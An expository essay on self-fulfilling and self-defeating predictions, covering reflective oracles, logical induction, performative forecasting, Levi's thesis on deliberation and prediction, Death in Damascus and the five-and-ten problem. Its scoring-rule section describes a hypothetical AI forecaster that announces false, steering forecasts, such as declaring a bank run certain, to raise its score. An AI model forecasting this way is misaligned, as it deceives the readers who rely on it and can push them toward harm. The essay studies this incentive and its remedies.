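A forecaster facing a downward jump can toss a coin. On heads it tells the agent with the cutoff that the chance of A is 49%, and on tails it says 50%. The agent takes A after every 49% and B after every 50%, so A happens about half the time, and the average forecast is 49.5%. A slightly weighted coin would make the average forecast exactly match how often A happens.

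Perdomo proves that a forecaster can always get close to calibration by randomizing, whatever the response function is, even if it jumps. The forecaster doesn't need to know the function, as long as it can make forecasts and observe the outcomes. It runs a procedure that stays calibrated even against an opponent who sees each forecast before choosing the outcome, then picks at random one of the forecasting rules the procedure used. After n observations, the remaining error is roughly proportional to 1/√n.

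These forecasts are true only in a weak sense, because they look calibrated only to someone who treats 49% and 50% as the same number. Anyone who sorts the occasions by forecast will find that A followed every 49% forecast and no 50% forecast. Perdomo's guarantee has a matching restriction in his own example, where it covers only tests that vary continuously with the forecast. Self-forecasts have a further problem, since an agent that knows its own rule is certain it will take A once the coin lands on heads, yet it still announces 49%.

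### Reflective oracles

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) puts the randomness in an oracle instead. In the theory of computation, an oracle is an imaginary device that a program can query and that answers in one step. Here, a query consists of a program M and a number p, and it means "Is the probability that M outputs 1 greater than p?" The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may give either answer, possibly at random.

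A contrary program queries the oracle about itself with p = 1/2 and does the opposite, outputting 0 after a yes and 1 after a no.

1. If its probability of outputting 1 were above 1/2, the oracle would always return yes and the program would always output 0, which is a contradiction.
2. If the probability were below 1/2, the oracle would always return no and the program would always output 1, which is also a contradiction.
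3. If the probability is exactly 1/2, the oracle is free to return yes half the time. The program then outputs 1 half the time, as required.

The same reasoning works at other cutoffs. If the program queries with p = 0.3 instead, the oracle must return yes 70% of the time, and the program outputs 1 with probability 0.3.

Each query must get a fresh random answer, because otherwise a program could look up the answer beforehand and do the opposite. A program can still determine its own probability of outputting 1 to any precision. The contrary program with the cutoff at 1/2 can query the oracle with p = 0.49 and get a definite yes, then query with p = 0.51 and get a definite no. It can therefore work out that its chance of outputting 1 is about 50%, but it can't predict the output of this particular run.

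With the oracle, f can take any value between 0 and 1 at the cutoff. A vertical segment therefore fills the jump in its graph, and the line f(p) = p crosses that segment. Fallenstein and colleagues use Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to prove that a reflective oracle exists for all programs at once. The theorem is a relative of Brouwer's that allows a function to have a range of values at one point.

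Reflective oracles were developed for agents that have to predict each other. In the game of Matching Pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One wins if the coins match, the other if they differ. Suppose both players are programs with unlimited computing power, and each has the other's code. If each runs the other's code to predict its choice, neither run ever finishes. Even if each could foresee the other's choice, whichever was about to lose would switch. With a reflective oracle, each player can query which option gives it a better chance of winning, and the only consistent result is that each plays heads half the time. In general, such agents play a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player could gain by changing only its own. Every Nash equilibrium also corresponds to some reflective oracle.

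No ordinary program can do everything the full oracle does, but a limited version is possible for a finite list of queries about programs that query only one another, and only a bounded number of times. Fallenstein and colleagues show how to turn this limited problem into a game whose equilibrium gives the oracle's answers. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) describes players built from reflective oracles whose strategies are "limit-computable", meaning a program can produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer. These players come close to a Nash equilibrium in the long run, even if they don't know the rules of the game at the start. But in general there is no signal that a guess has settled, so an agent that needs a forecast by a deadline can't tell whether the one it has is final.

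### Betting on sentences about the bet

An ordinary program can run the other well-known construction, at least in principle. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a reasoner that is uncertain only because it hasn't finished calculating. It might be unsure whether a distant digit of pi is a 7, or what some program (including its own) will output. Its probabilities are prices in a market. A share in a sentence pays one dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 10 cents means a probability of 10%. The paper gives an algorithm that sets prices so that no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount, provided a computer can work out the trader's strategy reasonably quickly. Given enough time, the algorithm prices "the nth digit of pi is a 7" at about 10 cents for large n, long before it could calculate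 the digit.

Each day, a market might price the sentence "today's price for this sentence is below 50 cents". If the price is 40 cents, the sentence is true and a buyer makes 60 cents per share. If the price is 60 cents, the sentence is false and a seller keeps 60 cents per share. If the market kept making either mistake, a trader with a simple strategy could make unlimited profits, so the price has to approach 50 cents. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) states the general theorem that, for any cutoff p, the price of "this price is below p" converges to p.

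Even so, no price is exactly right. At exactly 50 cents the sentence is false and its shares are worthless, while just below 50 cents it is true and they are worth a dollar. The sentence has the same downward jump as the agent with the cutoff, so it has no fixed point. Traders can't exploit this jump because Garrabrant and colleagues allow only traders whose orders vary continuously with the price. Such a trader can't buy heavily at 49.999 cents and sell heavily at 50, so it can't make a reliable profit once the price is close enough to the cutoff. Perdomo's coin-tossing forecaster avoids the problem in much the same way. A reflective oracle makes the act itself random, so 50% is its true probability, whereas each sentence in the market is definitely true or false, and 50% is only the best price that these traders can't exploit.

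Logical induction gives a reasoner good knowledge of its own opinions. If the probability it assigns to a sentence lies comfortably between 60% and 70%, it learns to be nearly certain that the probability is in that range. But Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantees hold only in the limit or with poor bounds on how long they take to apply, that the algorithm uses its resources inefficiently, and that it doesn't make decisions. They call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". An agent that must forecast a particular choice this afternoon therefore has no guarantee that its forecast will be accurate.

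### A bank run with three accurate forecasts

Many agents have the opposite problem of too many accurate forecasts. The obliging agent can truthfully announce either A or B. Oesterheld and colleagues give a richer example, in which a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the AI announces a probability p, the probability of a run becomes

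f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The last term is zero at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, so these are the fixed points. The AI can announce a 10% or a 90% chance of a run and be right either way.

Suppose the AI starts with a different forecast and keeps replacing it with the probability that the last one produced. From 50%, the forecast falls to 47.6%, then 44.6%, then 41.0%, and eventually 10%. From 70%, it rises to 71.8%, then 73.8%, and eventually 90%. An AI that announced exactly 60%, which is a fixed point, would be right, but the slightest error in either direction would grow with each update.

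The slope of f shows which fixed points attract. If f has slope 0.4 at a fixed point, as it does at 10%, an error of one percentage point shrinks to about 0.4 points after one update. At 90% the slope is 0.64, so errors shrink there too. At 60% it is 1.225, so they grow. If the slope stays strictly between −1 and 1 everywhere, with some room to spare, there is exactly one fixed point and repeated updating finds it from any starting point. (This is a case of Banach's fixed-point theorem.)

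Repeated updating can also save Peter, in Takács's example, from revising his self-prediction forever. If his response function is f(p) = 0.9 − 0.5p, his predictions run 90%, 45%, 67.5%, 56.25%, 61.9%, and approach 60%. He can stop once the changes are too small to matter. If the function is f(p) = 1 − p, his predictions alternate between 90% and 10% without end. This method never reaches the correct forecast of 50%, but moving only halfway toward each new value would reach it in one step.

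Palacio-Vera connects these patterns to two kinds of people. "Trackers" do what they expect others to do, as depositors do in a bank run. "Hermits" do the opposite, like drivers avoiding a road they expect to be jammed. If everyone is a tracker and fully believes the forecaster, a correct public forecast may be possible even when a correct private one isn't, because the announcement determines what will happen.

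Similar loops may exist inside one agent. The forum post *On decision-prediction fixed points* gives confidence as an example. People who think they can improve make the effort and do improve, while people who think they can't don't try, so both beliefs come true. The post recommends choosing the more productive belief, but this works only if both beliefs would be self-fulfilling for that person. If someone would fail either way, a confident forecast would only be less accurate.

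An accurate forecast can therefore still determine what happens. If an AI always announced 90% when announcing 10% would have been equally accurate, a reader who checked the newspaper's record would find no fault with the AI.

### A good score for a false forecast

Since several forecasts may be accurate, it matters how a forecaster chooses among them, and one natural idea is to reward it for accuracy. Oesterheld and colleagues show that a forecaster with this goal usually won't announce a fixed point at all. One of their scores is the quadratic score

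S(p, q) = 2p·q − |p|².

Here p lists the announced probabilities of the outcomes and q lists the true ones. The term p·q is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and |p|² is the sum of the squared announced probabilities. For a yes/no act, S equals 1 minus twice the expected Brier score, so a higher S is better. The score is proper, so an honest forecast would maximize S if forecasts had no influence on the outcome.

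An agent with f(p) = 0.4 + 0.4p has one fixed point, at 2/3. Announcing 2/3 makes the true probability 2/3 and gives an expected score of 2(4/9 + 1/9) − 5/9, or 0.556. Announcing 100% makes the true probability 80% and gives an expected score of 2 × 0.8 − 1, or 0.60, so the false forecast scores better. The expected score of announcing p is 0.2 + 0.8p − 0.4p², which rises until p = 1.

Splitting the Brier score into its two parts shows where the extra reward comes from.

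| Forecast of A | True probability | Penalty for misstating it | Uncertainty of the act | Quadratic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66.7% | 66.7% | 0 | 0.222 | 0.556 |
| 80% | 72% | 0.006 | 0.202 | 0.584 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.040 | 0.160 | 0.600 |

Exaggerating makes the agent's forecast less accurate but its behavior more predictable, and the second effect is larger. A comment under *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, a forum version of this work, suggests this may be one reason people are overconfident. If confidence makes success more likely, the forecast that balances the two effects will be more extreme than the true probability.

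Suppose the agent starts from the fixed point at 2/3 and raises its forecast by one percentage point. The penalty for misstating the probability is the square of the error, only about 0.00004, while the uncertainty of the act falls by about 0.0013, more than thirty times as much. With this score, some small dishonest change to the forecast improves the expected score at any fixed point strictly between 0 and 1, unless the forecast there has no influence on the act (to a first approximation) or the fixed point is exactly 1/2, where a small change in the probability barely affects the uncertainty. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a general version for every smooth, strictly proper scoring rule. If the response function is drawn at random from a suitably smooth distribution, then with probability 1 no forecast strictly between 0 and 1 is both a fixed point and the forecast with the best expected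 score.

Scoring can also push a forecast away from certainty. In the self-defeating case f(p) = 0.9 − 0.5p, the fixed point is 60%, but the best-scoring forecast is 57.5%, which makes the true probability 61.25%.

Oesterheld and colleagues also put a limit on how far the best-scoring forecast can be from the truth:

‖p − f(p)‖ ≤ L_f · L_G / γ.

The left side is the distance between the announced and the true probabilities. L_f is the greatest rate at which a change in the forecast can change the true probabilities. L_G is the greatest rate at which an honest forecaster's expected score changes as the probabilities change, so it measures the possible gain from making the outcome more predictable. γ measures how sharply that expected score curves, and so how heavily the scoring rule penalizes a misstatement. The forecast can be badly wrong only if it has a lot of influence or the rule penalizes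 errors lightly.

For a yes/no forecast under the quadratic score, the bound is L_f times the distance of the forecast from 1/2. If f(p) = 0.4 + 0.4p, then L_f is 0.4, and the bound for a forecast of 100% is 0.4 × 0.5, or 20 percentage points, which equals the error in the example. Under the logarithmic score, which corresponds to the usual training loss of language models, the worst case for the same L_f is about 9 points. Oesterheld and colleagues simulated about 950 random linear response functions with five possible outcomes. For the best-scoring forecasts under the quadratic score, the distance between the forecast probabilities and the resulting probabilities averaged 0.10.

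In the bank-run example, honest forecasts of 10% and 90% both earn a quadratic score of 0.82. Announcing that a run is certain makes the true probability 94.6% and earns 0.892, more than any other forecast. An AI that cared only about this score would therefore tell readers that a run was certain.

### Stable forecasts and other remedies

One response is to change the scoring rule. For yes/no forecasts whose influence has a known limit, Oesterheld and colleagues construct rules that bring the best-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to the truth. But these rules penalize the same error very unevenly. Misreporting a probability near 2/3 might cost the forecaster millions of dollars, while the same misreport near 1/2 costs a few cents. Any rule that achieves such accuracy provably has this defect. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

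A more promising response is to change what the forecaster optimizes. In 2020, Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt distinguished two standards for predictions that affect their own targets. A forecast is performatively optimal if it has the best score once its own influence counts, so it maximizes S(p, f(p)). A forecast p* is performatively stable if no other forecast would score better against the probabilities that p* itself brought about, so p = p* maximizes S(p, f(p*)) with f(p*) held fixed. In general, neither property implies the other. For the agent with f(p) = 0.4 + 0.4p, announcing 100% is optimal and announcing 2/3 is stable.

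Under a strictly proper scoring rule, the stable forecasts are exactly the fixed points. Once the true probabilities are held fixed, exaggeration has nothing to gain, and honesty is best again. (The word "stable" is a little misleading here. A 60% forecast of a bank run is performatively stable too, although repeated updating moves away from it.)

Several procedures lead to stable forecasts. The simplest is to repeatedly replace the forecast with the probability that would result from announcing it. If announcing p makes the probability f(p) = 0.4 + 0.4p, a forecast that starts at 100% moves to 80%, 72%, 68.8% and 67.5%, and approaches 66.7%. Machine-learning systems usually learn in small steps, each in the direction that would most improve the score. Treutlein and Hudson, in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, propose calculating each step as if the true probabilities were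 constant, even though the forecast affects them. Training that makes a forecast, observes one outcome and adjusts the forecast toward that outcome already does this on average. Prediction markets do something similar if each trader is small, because no single trader can move the price enough to profit from influencing the event.

*Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021), however, shows that stable predictions can score worse than optimal ones by an arbitrarily large margin. In an example from Perdomo's 2025 paper, an agent's probability of acting is one percentage point above any forecast up to 50% and one point below any higher forecast. Forecasts that hover randomly around 50% are calibrated in the limited sense described above, but their Brier score is about 0.25, the worst possible in this example. Always forecasting 0% would make the true probability 1% and score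 0.01. Perdomo concludes that a good predictor has to steer events as well as describe them.

Oesterheld and colleagues think a powerful AI that people consult for forecasts should ideally ignore its influence on the world. When honesty is the goal, their case is stronger than the case for steering, which means choosing a forecast for its effect on the outcome. A calibrated forecast of 50% scores poorly because the act really is uncertain, and the forecaster has told its audience so. A forecaster that steers to improve its score favors predictable outcomes, even harmful ones such as a bank run that is certain to happen. Steering makes more sense when someone has said which outcomes are good. A hospital that predicts heart disease would be delighted if its warnings helped prevent the disease, even though this would make its predictions wrong.

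Stability alone doesn't determine whether the newspaper ends up at 10% or 90%. With repeated updating, that depends on the starting point. Oesterheld and colleagues regard this as safer than letting the AI choose the fixed point that gives it the best score, and suggest using such an AI only where a single desirable fixed point exists. Other researchers would avoid the feedback by asking the AI what would happen if nobody read its forecast. The answer can be accurate for that case but badly wrong about what happens after somebody publishes it.

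Selecting among trained systems can also undo the effect of their training. Suppose developers train many versions of a forecaster with Treutlein and Hudson's method, then keep the version with the highest total score. Each version's score includes the effects of its own forecasts, so the selection favors versions that make events more predictable, even though no training step did.

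## Predicting an act while deciding on it

In the examples so far, an agent makes a forecast and then acts. Several philosophers think that someone who is still deciding what to do shouldn't have a forecast of that decision. Isaac Levi's slogan for this view is that deliberation crowds out prediction. According to the thesis, a diner who is choosing between red and white wine cannot rationally think there is a two-thirds chance of choosing red. The thesis applies only to the choice the diner is making now, so the waiter may think there is a two-thirds chance, and the diner may have thought so that morning or have a view about next Tuesday's wine.

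Levi's thesis does not depend on the agent being contrary. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) describes Bob, who tries to defy a machine that predicts his behavior. If Bob is also the machine, his problem becomes one of self-prediction. But the thesis applies just as much to a diner who would happily drink whatever they had predicted they would drink.

In *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, Rabinowicz distinguishes a weak thesis from a strong one. Under the weak thesis, the diner can't be certain of choosing or not choosing either wine. Under the strong thesis, they can't assign any probability to choosing either one. Most of the debate has been about the strong thesis.

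### Betting on one's own choice

Levi and Wolfgang Spohn, the main defenders of the strong thesis, start from a standard way of measuring belief. Suppose a bet pays a dollar if it rains. If someone would be equally willing to buy or sell it for 45 cents, their probability of rain is 45%, the ratio of the price to the prize.

Spohn argued in 1977 that this ratio is irrelevant when people bet on their own acts. In Rabinowicz's numerical version, Anna prefers B to A but would do A for a gain of more than 4 dollars. She is offered a bet that costs 10 dollars and pays 15 if she does A. She accepts, because she can then do A and gain 5 dollars. If the bet instead cost 4 dollars and paid 6, doing A would gain her only 2 dollars, so she would refuse. The ratio of price to prize is two-thirds in both cases. No ratio separates the bets she accepts from those she refuses, and Spohn concludes that she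 has no probability for A.

Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, reaches the same conclusion with a different argument. Suppose Anna prefers A to B, and a bet pays a dollar if she chooses A. She can buy the bet for 99 cents, choose A and collect the dollar. Even if she paid a full dollar, she would lose nothing. Her betting rate for A is therefore 100%, which would make her certain that she will choose A. But Levi counts something as an option only if the chooser regards it as a serious possibility, so B would no longer be an option. The same would happen to every inferior option in every choice, and principles of rational choice would have no options to rule out. Levi avoids this result by denying that Anna has probabilities for A and B.

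Rabinowicz objects that Levi has worked out what Anna would pay for the bet combined with A, not for the bet alone. A driver stuck behind a slow vehicle may be willing to change lanes and accelerate, but not to accelerate if they might not change lanes. Likewise, if Anna has any doubt that she will choose A, she shouldn't pay a dollar for a bet that can return at most a dollar.

Levi answers that his scenario rules out this doubt. Buying the bet and choosing A is a single option under Anna's control, so if she chooses it, she does both. If she could accept or refuse the bet but had no control over A, she could have an ordinary probability for A. But then she wouldn't be deliberating about A.

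Levi is right about his own scenario, but it shows that bets are a poor way to measure someone's confidence about their own acts. In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek (2016) is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight. He would be much less confident if he stood to win a million dollars for falling asleep, because he can picture himself lying awake at five in the morning. The bet would change the confidence it was supposed to measure. This doesn't show that he had no opinion about his sleep before anyone offered him the bet.

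Rabinowicz describes a bet that would avoid this problem in principle. Anna commits to a one-dollar bet on A at 30 cents without knowing whether the other party will make her buy it or sell it. The commitment gives her no reason to do A or to avoid it. She expects to lose by selling if her probability for A is above 30%, and by buying if it is below 30%. If she judges the deal by its worse side, she will accept only when her probability is exactly 30%. Rabinowicz admits that people would rarely know nothing about which side they will get.

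Hájek also questions whether Anna would be certain of A. She may be sure that she will choose rationally without yet knowing which option is rational, and deliberate to find out. If she sees the best option immediately, she has nothing to deliberate about. An agent's certainty that she will not do something also does not stop it from being an option in the ordinary sense, since a diner can be certain that she will not order a shot of petrol and still be able to order one.

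### Whether such probabilities are useful

Levi concedes that Anna could have probabilities for her options without contradicting herself, as long as they don't determine her betting rates. But he thinks they would be useless to her. Spohn had made this point more simply, writing that people choose the act they like best, "be its probability as it may".

James Joyce, a defender of causal decision theory, accepts part of this. In replies to Levi quoted in Liu and Price's *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (2019), he calls it fallacious to reason "I am likely to do A, so I should do A". But he argues that deliberation requires self-prediction, because agents need probabilities for their acts to understand themselves as the causes of what they do.

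Assigning probabilities to one's own options also has more practical uses. Rabinowicz suggests that a chooser can save time by giving little thought to an unattractive option they are unlikely to take. Hájek imagines choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, knowing that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he can't have a probability for going to Iraq, he can't have one for his wife's worrying either. The same would hold for everything else he thinks depends on his choice.

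Liu and Price reply in *Heart of DARCness* (2019) that such gaps are ordinary. In their example, Miss Marple was 75% confident before lunch that the butler did it. At lunch she discovered new evidence, and now she is pacing the garden, thinking it over. Reporting her probability as 75% would be misleading, and she has no new one yet. If the butler is likely to strike again, her probability for another murder is suspended too. They suggest that deliberation is also a kind of updating, so it produces the same kind of gap.

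This makes the gaps less alarming, but it doesn't show that they have to occur. Marple would presumably still rather bet on the butler than on the vicar. Rough and changing opinions are still opinions, and Hájek's choosers have them. Someone torn between two job offers can reasonably think, before deciding, that they have become more likely to accept one because that university added 10,000 dollars to the salary.

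### Toast and transparency

Liu and Price's main argument relies on a feature of self-knowledge that philosophers call transparency. Someone asked whether they believe it is raining normally answers by checking the weather, not by examining their own mind. Following the philosopher Richard Moran, Liu and Price say the same about action. A person deciding what to do answers "What am I going to do?" by considering what there is most reason to do.

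They illustrate this with a guest at a bed and breakfast. The owner asks whether the guest will have toast, and whether the guest expects to order toast today. The guest can answer the first question by deciding. While the guest is deciding, the second question just repeats the first. The guest could sensibly predict tomorrow's order, but deliberating about today's order takes the place of predicting it.

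This also answers a puzzle of Hájek's. He finds it odd that onlookers may assign probabilities to a choice when the chooser may not, since the chooser has all the public evidence and can also notice slight inclinations that nobody else can detect. Liu and Price agree that choosers have a special source of knowledge about what they will do. But they think this source is deliberation, and that people can't deliberate about a choice while treating themselves as a subject for prediction.

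The exclusion is probably not so complete. A guest who has ordered toast on 27 of the last 30 mornings can say "probably" while still looking at the menu. That answer may not help an owner who wants to know whether to start the toaster, but it isn't irrational. Liu and Price accept that a guest with a phone that predicts breakfast orders would have a probability available. They reply that the phone is not part of the agent, because it bears no responsibility for the guest's decision. They concede that anyone who uses "agent" or "credence" (degree of belief) more broadly can reject the thesis. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how to define these terms.

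Vavova argues in *Deliberation and prediction* that Hájek wins too easily, because he discusses decisions that are easy to carry out, such as those about wine and holidays, and parodies the argument from agency instead of reconstructing its best version. She prefers cases where the action is difficult. Suppose someone who has kept about 30% of their exercise resolutions is deciding whether to train for a marathon. Another person is sure to train, but has only a 30% chance of winning a place in the race by lottery. A bookmaker should offer the same odds on both, but Vavova thinks the runners should view their own chances differently, because sticking to the training is up to the runner and winning the lottery isn't. A runner who treats their own resolve like a lottery draw is mistaken, and may bring about the failure they predict.

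Vavova concludes only that deliberation "complicates" prediction, not that it eliminates it. The runner still needs the 30% figure to know that training will be hard and to arrange support. Vavova sketches two ways the figure could count for less. The runner might be entitled to more confidence than the statistics suggest, or might treat the statistics as weaker evidence.

Neither seems necessary. The track record comes from earlier resolutions that were also up to the runner, so being in control can't by itself justify better odds than 30%. What differs is what the runner can do about the odds. Finding a training partner may raise the chance of finishing the training, while nothing will raise the chance of winning a fair lottery. Vavova is right that the same number calls for different responses, but Hájek can agree with that and keep the number. (Whether someone with such a record can sincerely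 promise to run is a further problem about commitments.)

### Certain, but still up to the chooser

Hieronymi's draft *Prediction and Decision* (April 2026) explains the difference between predicting and deciding without ruling out either. A player who thinks they will lose a match may have predicted it, because the opponent is better, or decided it, because they want to throw the match. Either way, they believe they will lose, but they reached that belief by answering different questions. If they predicted it, they used evidence to answer "Will I lose?", a question anyone could ask about anyone. If they decided it, they answered "Shall I lose?" by considering reasons in favor of losing, and only the player can settle that question, by deciding.

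No amount of evidence answers the second question. Hieronymi imagines neuroscientists who put a chip in a volunteer's brain and say they will make the volunteer take a walk at lunchtime. The volunteer believes them and confidently predicts the walk. But to walk intentionally, the volunteer still has to decide to walk, and will do so for reasons such as the fresh air, not because a walk is likely.

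Many philosophers infer from this that predicting and deciding belong to separate standpoints, and that a person can't be certain of an act while deciding on it. Hieronymi thinks this confuses being certain of something with having no control over it. Someone may have a genetic condition with a 30% chance of becoming fatal whatever they do, so the outcome is uncertain but they have no decision to make about it. Someone else may be certain that they will marry their partner because they are certain of their decision to do so, and the marriage still depends on that decision.

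An opponent could say that such a person has already decided, so Hieronymi offers a case where the certainty comes from a friend. The close friend predicts that someone will adopt a child, and the person trusts the friend's judgment completely. But the decision is momentous, and the person doesn't yet see the reasons as the friend expects. As they gradually come to see them that way, they don't need to forget the prediction. If anything, they become more convinced that the friend knows them well.

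If this case is possible, and it seems to be, the weak thesis is false in any sense that matters to the person choosing. Levi could still say that not adopting was never a real option, since the person didn't regard it as a serious possibility. But by that standard, people who are certain they will marry have no choice about marrying, which is a strange thing to say about a decision they still have to make. (The harder cases for Hieronymi are those like Professor Procrastinate's, where people predict that they will act against their own judgment, which is a problem for planning.)

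### Intentions as beliefs that fulfil themselves

David Velleman's view, as Liu and Price present it through Joyce's work, is that an intention is or involves a belief about what one will do, and that this belief makes itself true. Suppose someone knows that they will have tea if they become convinced they will, and likewise for coffee. Even if earlier evidence favors tea, they can justifiably come to believe they will have coffee, because forming that belief gives them the evidence for it. Velleman calls this "epistemic freedom".

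This person is an obliging agent whose response function has fixed points at 0 and 1, so accuracy alone can't determine which drink they choose. In Joyce's account of deliberation, their preferences determine it. As coffee comes to look better, the person becomes more confident that they will decide on coffee, and the decision is complete when they are certain. Joyce (2007), in *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?*, concludes that people deliberating are free to believe what they want about their own acts.

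Hieronymi's account differs from Velleman's and Joyce's over what a decision rests on. For her, someone decides to drink coffee because of the taste or the caffeine, and evidence that they will drink it is irrelevant. For Velleman and Joyce, the decision also includes a belief that they will drink it, which is justified because it can make itself true.

An intention must be more than a self-fulfilling belief. Merton's anxious student believes they will fail, and fails because of that belief, but doesn't intend to fail. Joyce can account for this because he thinks an intention also includes something like a desire.

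Another difficulty, raised by Liu and Price, is that a belief's power to make itself true doesn't explain why a chooser may ignore earlier evidence. Suppose each face of a coin is printed with the sentence "This face won the toss." The sentence that lands face up is always true, but someone who knew the coin was biased would still have had good evidence about the result beforehand. Liu and Price think transparency explains why a chooser may ignore such evidence, and that Joyce and Levi mostly disagree about whether to call an intention a belief.

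### Death in Damascus

In some choices, the chooser's forecast affects which act looks best. In a story that Allan Gibbard and William Harper made famous among philosophers in 1978, a man meets Death in Damascus and learns that Death will come for him tomorrow. He can stay or flee to Aleppo. Death has already predicted which city the man will be in and will wait there. If the man picks the other city, he lives.

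Suppose that Death's predictions are right 90% of the time, whichever city the man picks. If the man thinks he will go to Aleppo with probability p, the chance that Death is waiting in Aleppo is

0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.8p.

According to causal decision theory, people should choose acts for the good results they cause and ignore results that the acts merely indicate. Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, gives the formula:

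U(A) = Σ P(K) · u(A, K).

Each K is a complete account of how the things the agent cares about might depend on what the agent does. P(K) is the probability of K, and u(A, K) is the value of doing A if K is true. In this case, either Death is in Damascus or Death is in Aleppo, and the man's choice can't affect which is true. If only survival matters to him, the value of each act is his chance of surviving.

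| Forecast that he goes to Aleppo | Chance that Death is in Aleppo | Survival if he goes | Survival if he stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 90% | 10% |
| 20% | 26% | 74% | 26% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 74% | 26% | 74% |
| 100% | 90% | 10% | 90% |

Once he is sure whether he will stay or go, he should do the opposite, so either decision gives him a reason to reverse it as soon as he makes it.

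A deliberator might instead change his forecast in small steps. Suppose he starts with a 20% forecast of going to Aleppo. Going then looks 48 points better than staying, so he leans toward it and raises his forecast by a quarter of that difference, to 32%. Going now looks only about 29 points better, so he raises the forecast to about 39%. Further steps take it to 44%, then 46%, and on toward 50%, where the two cities look equally good and he has no reason to revise it further.

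Rabinowicz uses this story against the strong thesis, because it's hard to describe the man's wavering without giving him probabilities for his own acts. Levi would answer that the man doesn't face a proper decision problem. Levi says the same about Newcomb's problem, another puzzle about choosing after a reliable predictor has acted, because the usual calculations need the probabilities he rejects.

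Causal decision theorists disagree about when the man may stop deliberating. If he applies the formula to his first forecast of 20%, he should leave for Aleppo at once. According to Hájek, Brian Skyrms and Frank Arntzenius both treat deliberation as repeated revision of such forecasts, and Arntzenius holds that it ends only when the forecasts reach an equilibrium. This seems better, because the man learns something about where Death is likely to be when he resolves to go to Aleppo, and it would be odd to ignore it.

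They also need to say what he should do once he reaches 50%, since the formula permits either city. Arntzenius calls finishing deliberation with these probabilities a "mixed decision", but it differs from tossing a coin. If the man tossed a coin that Death could not foresee, he would survive half the time, and Death would no longer be right 90% of the time. If Death keeps his 90% record, only one in ten people in the man's position survives, whichever city they choose, so the 50% in the table is a poor guide to how often such people live.

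The difference matters if one of the cities has some other advantage. Suppose the man dislikes the journey to Aleppo so much that he would give up ten percentage points of survival to avoid it. By the formula, the two acts are then equally good when he forecasts about a 44% chance that he will go, so he may still go. Evidential decision theorists, who judge an act by what the agent should expect on learning that he has done it, would tell him to stay, because his chance of surviving is 10% whichever city he chooses and staying spares him the journey.

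### Five dollars or ten

The man in Damascus has no stable forecast until he reaches 50%. A program that reasons about its own choice by proof can have the opposite problem, in which certainty about a bad choice leads it to make that choice. Suppose the program can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and its goal is to get as much money as possible. It has its own source code and the rules of the game, and it searches for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the five, I get x dollars, and if I take the ten, I get y dollars". When it finds one, it takes the five if x is larger and the ten if y is larger. The program may take the five, even though this procedure looks foolproof. Researchers working on the theory of AI agents call this the five-and-ten problem.

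Consider the following statement, S:

*If I take the five, I get 5 dollars, and if I take the ten, I get 0 dollars.*

In standard logic, an "if" statement counts as true whenever its first part is false. So if the program takes the five, the claim about the ten is automatically true. Suppose the program checks every possible proof of S, up to some very great length, before trying any other statement.

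1. Suppose S has a proof.
2. The program finds it, compares 5 with 0, and takes the five.
3. It gets 5 dollars, so the first half of S is true. It doesn't take the ten, so the second half is true as well.
4. Therefore, if S has a proof, S is true.

This doesn't yet show that S has a proof. But in 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved a surprising theorem about formal systems strong enough for arithmetic. If such a system can prove "if S has a proof, then S is true", it can prove S itself. The four steps only require following the program's code, so the system can carry them out. By Löb's theorem, S has a proof. The program finds it and takes the five. (A version of the theorem for proofs of limited length covers this program if the limit is large enough.)

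Löb's proof uses a sentence L that refers to itself, which one can build with the same quotation trick that lets a program print its own text:

*L: If L has a proof, then S is true.*

Suppose L has a proof. Checking a proof is mechanical, so the system can also prove that L has a proof. Together with L, this lets it prove S. So S has a proof, and by step 4, S is true. Therefore, if L has a proof, then S is true. That statement is L, so the system has proved L. Since L has a proof, S is true, and the system has proved S too.

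The program has made no logical error, and S is true of a program that takes the five. But S doesn't describe what would have happened if the program had taken the ten, which is the information needed for the decision.

The program's choice can depend on the order in which it searches for proofs. The correct comparison, that taking the five yields 5 dollars and taking the ten yields 10, has a short proof, and a program that tried it first would take the ten. In a more complicated situation the correct comparison could be much harder to prove, so a designer can't rely on the program finding that proof first.

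One repair is to have the program search, before it compares any payoffs, for a proof that it won't take the five or a proof that it won't take the ten. If it finds either, it immediately takes the bill it has proved it won't take. By the diagonal argument, the program then can't find either proof if its proof system is consistent.

With this rule in place, suppose again that S has a proof. The rules of the game also let the program prove that taking the ten pays 10 dollars. It can't get both 0 and 10 dollars, so it can prove that it won't take the ten. The new rule then makes it take the ten, and S is false. Step 2 of the earlier argument no longer works, and if the system proves only true statements, S has no proof. The program goes on to find the honest comparison and takes the ten. (Its search for proofs about its own choice must allow somewhat longer proofs than its search for comparisons.)

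The drawback is that the program can't predict its own choice. If it could prove that it would take the ten, it could prove that it wouldn't take the five, and the rule would make it take the five. An outsider can prove that the program takes the ten by assuming that the program's proof system is consistent. The program can't use this argument, because a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency.

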